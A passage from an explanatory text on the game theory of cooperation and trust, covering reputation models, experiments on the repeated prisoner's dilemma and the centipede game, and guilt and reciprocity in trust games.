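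This dependence on the type is also the main objection to the approach. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that a modeller who can choose the behavioural type can support almost any outcome. For any pair of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated game, and any probability of irrationality, however small, there is a behavioural type for which a long enough finite game has an equilibrium with average payoffs close to that pair.

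Suppose we want an outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that favours Bob. The players repeat a cycle of three rounds. They both cooperate in the first two, and in the third Ann cooperates while Bob defects. Ann averages 2 points per round and Bob about 3.7. Each player has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that follows this cycle until somebody departs from it, and then always defects. If a rational Ann departs, she gets at most 5 points in that round and then 1 per round, since everyone now knows that she is rational. If she follows the cycle, she has at least a 1 per cent chance of averaging 2 points for the rest of the game. When more than about 500 rounds remain, that chance is worth more than the immediate gain. Bob has even more reason to follow the cycle, so both keep to it for most of a very long game.

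The same method can support an outcome in which the players cooperate in only one round out of twenty and average 1.1 points each. In some other two-player games, players can hold each other below the payoffs of any one-shot equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Maskin need a more elaborate type to cover every outcome. This type punishes a departure for a fixed number of rounds, returns to the original pattern, and saves some punishments for a final phase. A small doubt about types then supports the same range of outcomes as endless repetition, so in this sense it explains no more.

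Fudenberg and Maskin's own partial answer is that anyone who finds some kinds of irrationality more plausible than others can judge an equilibrium by the kind it requires. A type that follows tit-for-tat is easier to believe in than one that lets Bob exploit Ann every third round. Kreps and colleagues also point out that tit-for-tat is simple and natural, and that it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If we accept tit-for-tat as the only behavioural type, Kreps and colleagues' limit on defection applies to every sequential equilibrium, which is a much stronger result than showing that cooperation is possible. Experiments are needed to test whether real players have such types in mind.

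### Doubt about the last round

Players who are certain of each other's type can also cooperate if they are slightly unsure when the game ends. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to permit cooperation.

The working paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a small departure from common knowledge of the game's length. The players always know the number of rounds to within one. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that they know it, and so on, up to a number of levels equal to ε times the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and ε at 1 per cent, the players have a 99 per cent chance of knowing the exact length, with ten levels of such knowledge. Backward induction from the last round to the first would need about a thousand levels, so the argument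 for defection can fail even though everyone almost certainly knows when the game will end.

Neyman's result covers the same range of outcomes as Fudenberg and Maskin's, so it has the same drawback of making cooperation possible without predicting it. Together, the two results show that the prediction of constant defection is fragile. It depends on common knowledge of both the players' types and the length of the game, and people outside a laboratory rarely have common knowledge of either.

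### Testing for reputation

In 1993 James Andreoni and John Miller published the first well-known test of the model. The test had four versions, and subjects made 200 choices in each (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

| Version | What subjects played |
|---|---|
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game |
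| Strangers | 200 single rounds |
| Computer50 | As Partners, but with a 50 per cent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | As Partners, but with a 0.1 per cent chance of facing the computer |

Subjects cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of subjects in all three versions with repeated play were cooperating in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50 per cent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in the last. This is roughly the pattern the model predicts, and the higher rate in Computer50 suggests that subjects responded to the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player.

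Strangers could not build reputations, and by the last ten rounds they were cooperating less than 30 per cent of the time, though they never stopped altogether. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that the population contains a significant number of altruistic types and that the reputations are "well-deserved". If so, Ann's doubt about Bob is justified, and the experimenters did not have to create it. This may also be why a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting a computer made so little difference.

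In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared 20 single rounds with two games of ten rounds. In the repeated games, the cooperation rate started above 50 per cent and ended below it. The rate was always lower in the single rounds, but still well above zero. They concluded that reputation and altruism both contributed and that neither could explain all the results. About a quarter of the subjects still cooperated in the last round of their second repeated game, when a selfish player no longer has a reason to protect a reputation.

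Chakraborty (2023) separated these motives in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ninety students played five-round games in which the payoffs shrank each round, in some sessions to a quarter of the previous round's. In those sessions, a player who defected on a cooperative partner in round 1 gained 600 units of laboratory money, while cooperation in all the later rounds could add less than 270. A selfish player would therefore never cooperate, even with a partner certain to play tit-for-tat. Many students cooperated anyway. They also cooperated more in the last round when the payoffs had shrunk faster, as we would expect if they got a fixed satisfaction from cooperating that mattered more when less money was at stake.

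Chakraborty estimates that 40 to 49 per cent of the subjects were selfish and cooperated only for future gains. Another 36 to 45 per cent took extra satisfaction in mutual cooperation. Kreps and colleagues used this preference in the second version of their model and assumed that players who had it might be very rare, but in this sample they were nearly as common as selfish players.

If cooperation depends on reputation, it should collapse when a player's past behaviour shows that they are only imitating tit-for-tat. Cox and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 264 students, who played ten-round games in which one player moved first in each round. After five games, they began without warning to show first movers in half of the sessions how their new partners had played so far. Many second movers had betrayed a cooperative partner and could no longer pass for tit-for-tat types. Yet Embrey and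 colleagues report that cooperation was higher when these histories were visible, though the difference was only marginally significant. Only about a quarter of the second movers whose record should have exposed them as rational mostly defected from the start in the later games.

A first mover who sees that a partner usually cooperates for seven or eight rounds before defecting learns that the partner isn't a tit-for-tat type, but also that the two can benefit from seven rounds of cooperation. Cox and colleagues explain their results with a model in which players consider when the partner is likely to stop cooperating, but not whether the partner is rational or what the partner expects of them.

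### Learning when to stop

A plan of this kind is called a threshold strategy. The player cooperates as long as the partner does until a chosen round, then defects. A player can cooperate for a long time this way without believing that the partner might be a behavioural type. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's threshold is equally likely to be any of the ten rounds, or that he will never defect first. With the payoffs used here, her best reply is to cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9. But if she learns that Bob always defects from round 9, she should defect from round 8, and if he learns this, he should defect from round 7. As players gain experience, cooperation should unravel one round at a time, as backward induction predicts.

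Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether it does. In a study by Selten and Rolf Stoecker, the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in their thirteenth game to 7.4 in their twenty-fifth. In Andreoni and Miller's Partners version, the average round of the first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, resolved the conflict by reanalysing data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and running a new one with up to 30 games per subject.

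They found that beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they gain experience, they settle on threshold strategies, so the accidental early defections disappear and the average first defection comes later. In the older data, 52 per cent of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first game and 79 per cent in the last. Meanwhile, among pairs who began by cooperating, cooperation broke down earlier and earlier. In the version of the new experiment that most favoured cooperation, the most common round for a breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

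The new experiment used games of four and eight rounds, each with an easy and a difficult set of payoffs. For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a partner must be to cooperate conditionally before cooperation is worth trying. This is nearly the same calculation that gave Ann a threshold of 1/19, but it assumes that the cooperating player does not defect in the last round. That assumption would raise Ann's threshold to 1/17.

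| Version | Probability of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The important comparison is between the two middle rows, where the games lasted 4 and 8 rounds but the payoffs made cooperation equally risky. There was no significant difference in how often subjects began by cooperating. If they had cooperated because they found backward induction difficult, they should have cooperated more in the longer game, since working back from round 8 takes more steps than working back from round 4. They seem instead to have weighed the possible gains against the risk of meeting a defector, as Ann does in the simple example.

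Players' conversations also fit this picture better than they fit deliberate imitation. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, teams of two discussed each move before making it. Teams tried to guess when the other team would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but did not consider that the other team might be doing the same. Kagel and McGee describe this as a failure of common knowledge of rationality. This failure differs from the one Kreps and colleagues had in mind, in which players calculate perfectly and doubt only each other's type.

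However, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that subjects' expectations of what their partners would do were generally accurate, with some systematic errors. The strategies that subjects attributed to their partners were broadly the kinds that people used. This also bears on Fudenberg and Maskin's objection, because most of the types that a modeller could invent are irrelevant if people's beliefs roughly match how others play. Embrey and colleagues, for example, found nobody who cooperated unconditionally, and even their most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times.

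A laboratory session is too short to show whether unravelling reaches the first round. Embrey and colleagues therefore estimated how each subject learned and simulated a thousand games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round game, it was still declining after a thousand games, but so slowly that first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a long time. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulation only slightly sped up the decline, which suggests that the payoffs mattered more than special types.

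Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much longer experiment and reached a different conclusion about those types. They recruited people online to play 20 games of ten rounds on each of 20 consecutive weekdays, and 94 people completed the study. As in the shorter experiments, players at first defected earlier each day, but this unravelling stopped after about a week. Between 15 and 20 per cent of games had no defection, and most of the other pairs still cooperated until the last few rounds.

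The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 players never joined in the unravelling. In at least 80 per cent of their games from the seventh day on, they cooperated for as long as their partner did, although they earned significantly less than the others every day after the first. Most said in a survey at the end that they had done so on purpose, even after seeing that others were selfish. The remaining players moved their thresholds earlier, to somewhere between round 7 and round 10, and left them there. With so many conditional cooperators, defecting even earlier would have lowered their earnings. In the study's learning model, a large enough minority of such cooperators can keep a selfish majority cooperating permanently.

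## Limited reasoning and noisy choice in the centipede game

The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues assumes that players calculate perfectly, but other models let players make mistakes or think only a few steps ahead. Economists have tested these models mainly on the centipede game, because backward induction gives a clear answer there and people rarely follow it.

### The first experiment

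McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used two pots of money, one four times the size of the other. The mover could stop and take the larger pot, leaving the smaller one to the other player, or pass, which doubled both pots. The six-move version had these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
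| Bob stops at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Ann stops at move 5 | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| Bob stops at move 6 | $3.20 | $12.80 |
| Nobody stops | $25.60 | $6.40 |

In a four-move version, Ann got $6.40 and Bob $1.60 if neither stopped. Some sessions had higher stakes. The 138 subjects were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

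Backward induction predicts that Ann stops at once. This happened in only 37 of 662 games, while 23 games reached the end, according to Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*. Players became more likely to stop with each move. One subject stopped at every opportunity and nine never stopped, according to a Caltech magazine article, Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994). A later replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found that play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

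Passing requires little trust in this game. Suppose the larger pot holds x. A player who passes gets x/2 if the other then stops, and can get 4x if the other passes too. If the other passes with probability p, passing is the better choice when

(1 − p)x/2 + 4px > x, that is, when p > 1/7.

At every move except the last, passing pays if the other player is likely enough to pass next. At the last move, passing always costs Bob money. Early in the game, people passed much more often than this required, so even a selfish player with accurate expectations would have passed. The models differ in why Ann might expect Bob to pass.

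### Kindness

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their own results by adapting the reputation model. They assumed that 5 per cent of players were altruists who pass at every move, and that everyone knew this. A player who weighted their own payoff by 7/9 and the other player's by 2/9 would be willing to play this way.

In the four-move game, a selfish Ann then always passes at move 1. A selfish Bob passes at move 2 just often enough that a pass raises the probability that he is an altruist from 5 per cent to 1/7, the level at which Ann is willing to pass again. Counting both types, Bob stops 65 per cent of the time at move 2, and the mover stops 86 per cent of the time at each of moves 3 and 4. A few altruists can therefore account for a lot of passing by selfish players. But Ann never stops at move 1 in this simple version, and some subjects did, so McKelvey and Palfrey also allowed for random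 errors and differing beliefs about altruists.

With Mark Fey, they tested the explanation in a second experiment. The pots started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other. The total never grew, so altruists had no reason to pass, and selfish players had no reason to imitate them. Yet more than half of the games continued beyond the first move, although they all ended early.

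### Mistakes

The three researchers turned instead to quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but costlier mistakes are rarer. Players also know that others make mistakes and take this into account. In the usual version, a player chooses option j with probability

P(j) = exp(λu(j)) / [exp(λu(1)) + exp(λu(2)) + …],

where u(j) is the expected payoff from option j. That payoff depends on how often the other players choose each of their own options, and their choices must follow the same formula. If λ is zero, everyone chooses at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

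In this example, players in the four-move game apply the formula separately at each move, with λ set to 2 and payoffs in dollars. The calculation starts from the last move.

| Move | Payoff from stopping | Expected payoff from passing | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bob) | $3.20 | $1.60 | 96% |
| 3 (Ann) | $1.60 | $1.02 | 76% |
| 2 (Bob) | $0.80 | $1.05 | 38% |
| 1 (Ann) | $0.40 | $0.99 | 24% |

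Passing at move 4 costs Bob $1.60, so he does it only 4 per cent of the time. But that small chance reduces Ann's expected loss from passing at move 3, and she passes 24 per cent of the time. This is above 1/7, so Bob does better by passing than by stopping at move 2. A player who never made mistakes would therefore pass at moves 1 and 2.

This kind of trust doesn't depend on goodwill. Bob passes at move 2 because Ann may blunder at move 3, and he would stop if he knew she was careful enough. Engineering & Science reports that the model fitted both experiments without assuming any altruists.

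### Levels of reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium still requires players to predict correctly how often others make mistakes. Level-k models replace these predictions with a simple guess. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and in general

level k's plan = the best reply to level (k − 1)'s plan.

In the six-move game, Ann can plan to stop at move 1, 3 or 5, or never to stop. Iriberri and colleagues assume that a level-0 player picks each of the four available plans with probability 1/4. Against such a Bob, a level-1 Ann can expect $0.40 from stopping at move 1, $1.25 from planning to stop at move 3 and $3.45 from planning to stop at move 5. If she never stops, she can expect

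($0.20 + $0.80 + $3.20 + $25.60) / 4 = $7.45.

The higher levels follow from this choice and from Bob's.

| Level | Ann's plan | Bob's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each plan with probability 1/4 | Each plan with probability 1/4 |
| 1 | Never stop | Stop at move 6 |
| 2 | Stop at move 5 | Stop at move 6 |
| 3 | Stop at move 5 | Stop at move 4 |

If we continue in this way, level 6 is the lowest level at which Ann stops at move 1. From level 1 up, every player is rational given their beliefs, but each thinks the other reasons one step less. A level-1 Ann trusts Bob because she thinks he chooses at random. A level-2 Bob passes because he thinks Ann is a level-1 player who will never stop, and he plans to exploit this at move 6.

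Cognitive hierarchy models let players expect a mixture of lower levels. The share of players at level k usually follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but wrongly believes that nobody else has reached level k. The player therefore gives each lower level j the probability

f(j) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

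In Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's version for sequential games, level-0 players choose at random at each move, and all others update their beliefs as they play. Hu, Lin and colleagues estimated τ at 1.25 in a pilot study with 16 participants (*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, 2025). With this value, a level-2 Ann starts the six-move game believing that Bob is level 0 with probability 4/9 and level 1 with probability 5/9.

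A level-0 Bob passes half the time, while a level-1 Bob always passes before move 6 and stops there. If Bob passes twice, the probability that he is level 0 falls to 1/6, so Ann thinks there is only a 1/12 chance that he will pass at move 6. She needs a chance of at least 1/7 to justify passing, so she stops at move 5. Under her original beliefs, the chance would have been 2/9 and she would have passed. Bob's passes are evidence that he is not choosing at random, which makes Ann less willing to trust him, whereas Binmore treated a pass as evidence of irrationality.

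Some experimenters let subjects play move by move, while others ask them to choose a stopping point in advance. The model also predicts that players will stop later when they choose in advance, a difference that standard game theory rules out. A level-0 Ann has a 1/8 chance of never stopping if she chooses at each of her three moves, but a 1/4 chance if she picks one of four plans. Higher-level players should respond by waiting longer. Hu and colleagues had the same subjects play six centipede games in both ways, and in all six the subjects stopped later when they chose a plan. A model combining levels of reasoning with payoff-sensitive mistakes best fitted the sizes of the effects.

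### The dispute over chess players

If Ann passes because she expects mistakes or shallow reasoning from Bob, she should stop once she knows that he is an expert. If she passes because she trusts his kindness, his expertise should matter less. Chess players are a natural group to test because they are used to thinking several moves ahead.

In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players, including every Grandmaster, stopped at the first move when playing each other. In a laboratory experiment, chess players stopped at the first move less often when they faced students than when they faced each other. According to the working-paper version (2009), the backward-induction outcome was ten times as common when students faced chess players as when students faced each other. These differences suggest that players' expectations of their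 opponents mattered, as well as their own ability.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result. The payoffs were ten times McKelvey and Palfrey's, starting at $4 and $1. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers ended the game on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

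The two designs differed slightly. Levitt and colleagues' subjects also played two other games with the same partner, which might have encouraged them to cooperate. However, they didn't know about later games when they started, and among pairs who played the centipede game first, only 1.9 per cent stopped at the first move. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that their opponents played chess. Levitt and colleagues didn't tell their players this, but the players probably guessed it from the setting.

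Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing on a draw or a split of the prize money. But causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* shows that Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data also came from tournaments, so this would explain the gap only if customs differed between the events. None of these differences convincingly explains a gap between 69 and 4 per cent.

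The other two games give a clearer result. In one, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second mover can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Finding this strategy requires reasoning backward from the end, but it works whatever the opponent believes or wants. In 57 per cent of pairs, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes from then on. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either this game or a harder version. Those of the fifteen who moved first in the centipede game had ten chances in total to stop on the first move, and they continued every time.

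Inability to reason backwards therefore doesn't explain why they passed. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, rather than the $4 they would have got by stopping, so a selfish player with accurate beliefs about the others would also have passed.

Some choices in the experiment do point to kindness. Of the players who reached the sixth and last move, 37 per cent passed, although this cost them $64 and they had nothing to gain from a reputation by then. Shallow reasoning can't explain this unless players were choosing at random, and such an expensive mistake should be rare under quantal response. One Grandmaster volunteered a reason for passing: "But this man is my friend. I can trust him."

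### Which model fits which player

Iriberri and colleagues argue that experiments with a single centipede game cannot separate the explanations. They used 16 six-move games, including McKelvey and Palfrey's. Depending on the game, the total payoff grew, shrank, stayed constant or went up and down as players passed. Each of the 151 subjects at the University of the Basque Country chose a plan for every game and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, so nobody could learn from experience or build a reputation.

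| Plan | Subjects in Ann's role | Levels that predict it | Subjects in Bob's role | Levels that predict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first opportunity | 4% | None from 1 to 3 | 19% | None from 1 to 3 |
| Stop at the second | 33% | None from 1 to 3 | 27% | 3 |
| Stop at the third | 41% | 2 and 3 | 51% | 1 and 2 |
| Never stop | 22% | 1 | 4% | None from 1 to 3 |

The 22 per cent of Anns who never stopped could be level-1 players, altruists who wanted the largest total, or optimists who hoped for the largest payoff. In games where the total shrinks with every pass, an altruist should stop at once, but an optimist in Ann's role should still never stop. Comparing each subject's choices across all the games made it possible to estimate which model described that person best.

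Level-k reasoning accounted for 57 to 63 per cent of subjects, most often at level 1. Quantal response accounted for 27 to 29 per cent, backward induction for 8 to 11 per cent, optimism for 3 per cent and altruism for almost none. Iriberri and colleagues also tried a version of McKelvey and Palfrey's model in which selfish players expect to meet some altruists. It fitted 11 per cent of subjects, but only if they believed that 68 per cent of the others were altruists.

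These figures describe tendencies more than fixed ways of playing. In one set of estimates, a level-1 subject made the choice that level 1 predicts only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under random choice. The subjects also chose plans in advance, which Hu and colleagues found can delay stopping. Not all the evidence counts against altruism. Paul Healy asked players directly how they valued the outcomes and found evidence that they cared about others' payoffs, although Iriberri and colleagues point out that the total payoff grew in every game in that study.

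### Asking players what they believe

Players' choices can often be explained in several ways, so Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, also asked players about their beliefs. At the University of Pittsburgh, 120 students played 15 rounds of a three-move centipede game. For half of them, the total payoff grew as play continued, and for the others it stayed constant. In both versions, if the players care only about money, Ann should pass at move 1 if the chance that Bob will pass is above 1/3, and Bob should pass at move 2 if the chance that Ann will pass again is above 2/3.

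Ann predicted whether Bob would pass. Bob then gave a probability for each combination of Ann's plan and her prediction, and gave these probabilities again if she passed. This let Wang check whether players chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs, and whether they thought their opponents did. Players often, but not always, chose the best reply, and they did so more often when the total payoff was constant.

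Under common strong belief in rationality, a Bob who has just seen Ann pass should be certain that she expected him to pass and planned to stop at move 3. Wang found that Bobs were seldom certain of this. The test is strict, because even a Bob who was 95 per cent sure of this explanation would fail it. But the results suggest that a surprising move weakens people's confidence in each other's rationality. In the constant-total game, Bobs became more confident over the rounds that Ann would be rational and would expect the same of them. After a pass, however, they were even less likely than Bobs in the growing game to be certain of this.

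Wang's test of rationality counts only money, so a player who wanted a larger total payoff could look irrational. Wang suggests that some players have this preference, which would explain why passing was more common when the total grew. If Bob had this preference, he could see Ann pass, still believe she was rational, and pass himself, even if he expected her to stop at the next move.

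## Trusting first: exposure, repayment and beliefs about beliefs

Passing in the centipede game can depend on several later moves by both players, so it is hard to say how much of it is trust. The trust game has one decision to trust and one reply. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) gave two players $10 each. Ann, the first mover, could send Bob any part of her $10, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. Bob could then return as much of the tripled money as he liked.

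If Ann sends everything, the two have $40 between them instead of $20. But a rational Bob who cares only about money returns nothing, and if Ann knows this about him, she sends nothing. Common knowledge of selfish rationality therefore implies that no money changes hands, although one layer of knowledge is enough, as it was for Hume's farmers. Each pair played once and anonymously, so Bob could not gain a reputation and Ann could not punish him.

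EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first movers sent something. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned more than the partner had sent and another 12 returned $1 or nothing. First movers lost about 50 cents on average.

In a second treatment, 28 new pairs read a report of these results before they played. First movers sent slightly more than in the first treatment, even though the report showed that many second movers had kept nearly everything. Second movers returned more this time, so first movers made an average profit of $1.10.

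Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants in total. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game online with 7,236 people in representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Data | Share of endowment sent | Share returned |
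|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first treatment | 52% | 30% |
| Berg and colleagues, second treatment | 54% | 40% |
| Johnson and Mislin, average | 50% | 37% |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 60% | 34%, counting the second mover's own endowment |

When the experimenter triples the money, Ann breaks even if Bob returns a third of what he receives. The average in the meta-analysis is just above a third, but some of its experiments only doubled the money, and in those she needs half. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that first movers lost money in many of the earlier studies. The last row is more favourable to Ann than it looks, because the 34 per cent is a share of everything Bob holds, including his own 10 units. If she sends 6 units, he holds 28 and returns about 9.5.

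Results also varied widely between studies. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, cites one study in which people sent 31 per cent of their money and another in which they sent 76 per cent. Differences in experimental procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in amounts sent and 30 per cent of the variation in shares returned.

### Believing, acting and repaying

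Experimenters often call the amount Ann sends "trust", but sending money is an act that exposes her to a loss. Trust in the earlier sense is the belief she acts on, her probability that Bob will repay. Trustworthiness is Bob's willingness to repay.

Some of what looks like trust is generosity, since Ann can send money without much belief that it will come back. Kovacs and colleagues also had their participants play a dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. The amount people gave there explained 13 per cent of the variation in how much they sent in the trust game, and predicted it better than anything else did, including how much they expected to get back.

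People can also treat a risk differently because another person controls it. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people demand a higher chance of success when they rely on someone's honesty than when they enter an equivalent lottery, and called this betrayal aversion. But *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) reports that many people who trust in the game would turn down the equivalent lottery. The two findings differ in direction, but in both cases a person's belief and attitude to ordinary risk are not enough to predict whether they will trust.

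### How likely repayment must be

Suppose Bob will either return a share s of the tripled money or keep all of it, and Ann thinks he will repay with probability p. For each dollar she sends, she expects to get back 3sp dollars, so sending pays when

p > 1/(3s).

If repayment means returning half, she needs a probability of repayment above 2/3 to expect a profit. If it means returning two-thirds, she needs a probability above 1/2. If he would return only a third, she cannot profit even when she is certain of repayment.

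The formula does not include the amount Ann sends, so if she cares only about her expected earnings and expects the same share back whatever she sends, she should send all $10 or nothing. Only 7 of Berg and colleagues' 32 first movers did so. Caution or limited generosity could explain the rest, but Bob's response may also depend on how much she sends. The six people who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, while the five who sent $10 got back only $10.20, though these groups are small.

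A smaller version of the game removes the choice of amount. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, use these payoffs in euros:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not trust Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Ann trusts Bob and he shares | 2 | 2 |
| Ann trusts Bob and he takes everything | 0 | 4 |

Ann's expected payoff from trusting is 2p, so she does better by trusting when p is above 1/2. A selfish Bob takes everything whatever she believes, but if he cares about her beliefs, p can affect his choice as well as hers.

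### Guilt and being trusted

In ordinary game theory, a player's satisfaction depends only on how the game ends. Psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, lets it depend on beliefs too. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, model guilt as a dislike of giving people less than they expected. Bob's utility is

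his money − g × (what Ann expected − what Ann gets),

where g measures his sensitivity to guilt and the bracket counts as zero if she gets at least what she expected.

In the small trust game, Ann expects 2p when she trusts Bob. Sharing gives him a utility of 2 and taking everything gives him 4 − 2gp, so he shares if gp is above 1. He doesn't know p, so he must rely on his belief about Ann's belief, called a second-order belief.

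Ann's decision to trust Bob gives him information about p, the probability she assigns to his sharing. Suppose g is 2.5 and Bob at first thinks p is only 0.2. Then gp is 0.5, and he would rather take the money. But a rational Ann who cares only about her own earnings would not trust him unless p were at least 0.5. Once she has trusted him, he must conclude that gp is at least 1.25, so he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she can be sure that he will share.

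The argument works whenever g is above 2. If g is below 1, Bob takes everything even if Ann was certain he would share. Between 1 and 2, expectations can be self-fulfilling. With g at 1.5, Bob shares if he thinks Ann was 90 per cent confident that he would, and takes everything if he thinks she was 60 per cent confident. This may be why promises help even when nobody can enforce them. If Bob promises to share and Ann believes him, breaking the promise would disappoint her more.

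This mechanism requires Bob to be confident that Ann is rational. If he thinks she trusted him out of generosity or carelessness, he can no longer infer from her choice that she expected much of him, and he may feel free to take the money. In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, a small doubt about a player's rationality supports cooperation, but here a similar doubt can undermine it.

The guilt formula also gives unreasonable expectations the same weight as reasonable ones. Battigalli and Dufwenberg imagine a taxi driver who expects a passenger to tip everything in her wallet. According to the formula, a passenger with g above 1 would do so, but a real one might be annoyed and give nothing.

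### Reciprocity

Matthew Rabin's model of 1993 starts from a different motive: people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are unkind. Ann's kindness is the amount she expects Bob to get, minus the average of the most and the least she could have let him get. Bob's kindness to her has the same definition, and his utility is

his money + r × Ann's kindness × Bob's kindness,

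where r is his sensitivity to reciprocity. The product is positive if both are kind or both are unkind.

If Ann trusts Bob, she expects him to get 4 − 2p. If she doesn't, he gets 1. Her kindness in trusting him is half the difference between these payoffs, or 3/2 − p. Ann gets 2 if Bob shares and 0 if he takes, so his kindness is 1 if he shares and −1 if he takes. He therefore shares when r(3/2 − p) is above 1.

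The more Ann expected him to share, the less kind she was, because she expected to benefit. Her confidence therefore strengthens his guilt about not sharing but weakens his motive to reciprocate.

| Ann's probability that Bob will share | Guilt sensitivity at which Bob shares | Reciprocity sensitivity at which Bob shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | above 2 | above 1 |
| 3/4 | above 4/3 | above 4/3 |
| 1 | above 1 | above 2 |

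Reciprocity can also prevent people from cooperating. In one of Rabin's examples, a couple would like to spend the evening together, either at the opera or at a boxing match. If each expects the other to spoil the evening on purpose, each may give up a pleasant evening to spoil the other's. They go to different places, and neither wants to change plans.

### Do expectations cause repayment?

Many experiments have found that second movers are more likely to share if they think their partner expects it. Guilt would produce this correlation, but so would projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. If Bob was going to share anyway, he may suppose that most people share, and therefore that Ann expects it. His intention would then explain his belief, rather than the reverse. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2010 by telling second movers what their partners had said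 they expected, and the correlation almost disappeared.

In an experiment with 160 pairs, Attanasi and colleagues asked second movers in most of the pairs to imagine that they had taken all €4 from a partner who trusted them, and could now give some back. The second movers stated how much they would return if the partner had put the chance of sharing at 0 per cent, at 10 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. Guilt should make the repayment rise with the partner's expectation, and reciprocity should make it fall. Since each person answered for every expectation, projection cannot explain the pattern of the answers. Guilt was the most common motive, though people differed widely.

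In 80 pairs, the experimenters then showed Bob's answers to Ann, made sure both knew that she had seen them, and had the two play the game. If the answers show a strong sense of guilt, Ann should expect Bob to share. He knows that she has seen them, so he should believe that she expects him to share, which gives him a reason to do so. As predicted, Ann trusted more and Bob shared more in pairs where she had seen such answers. Strongly guilt-averse second movers shared less when their answers stayed private.

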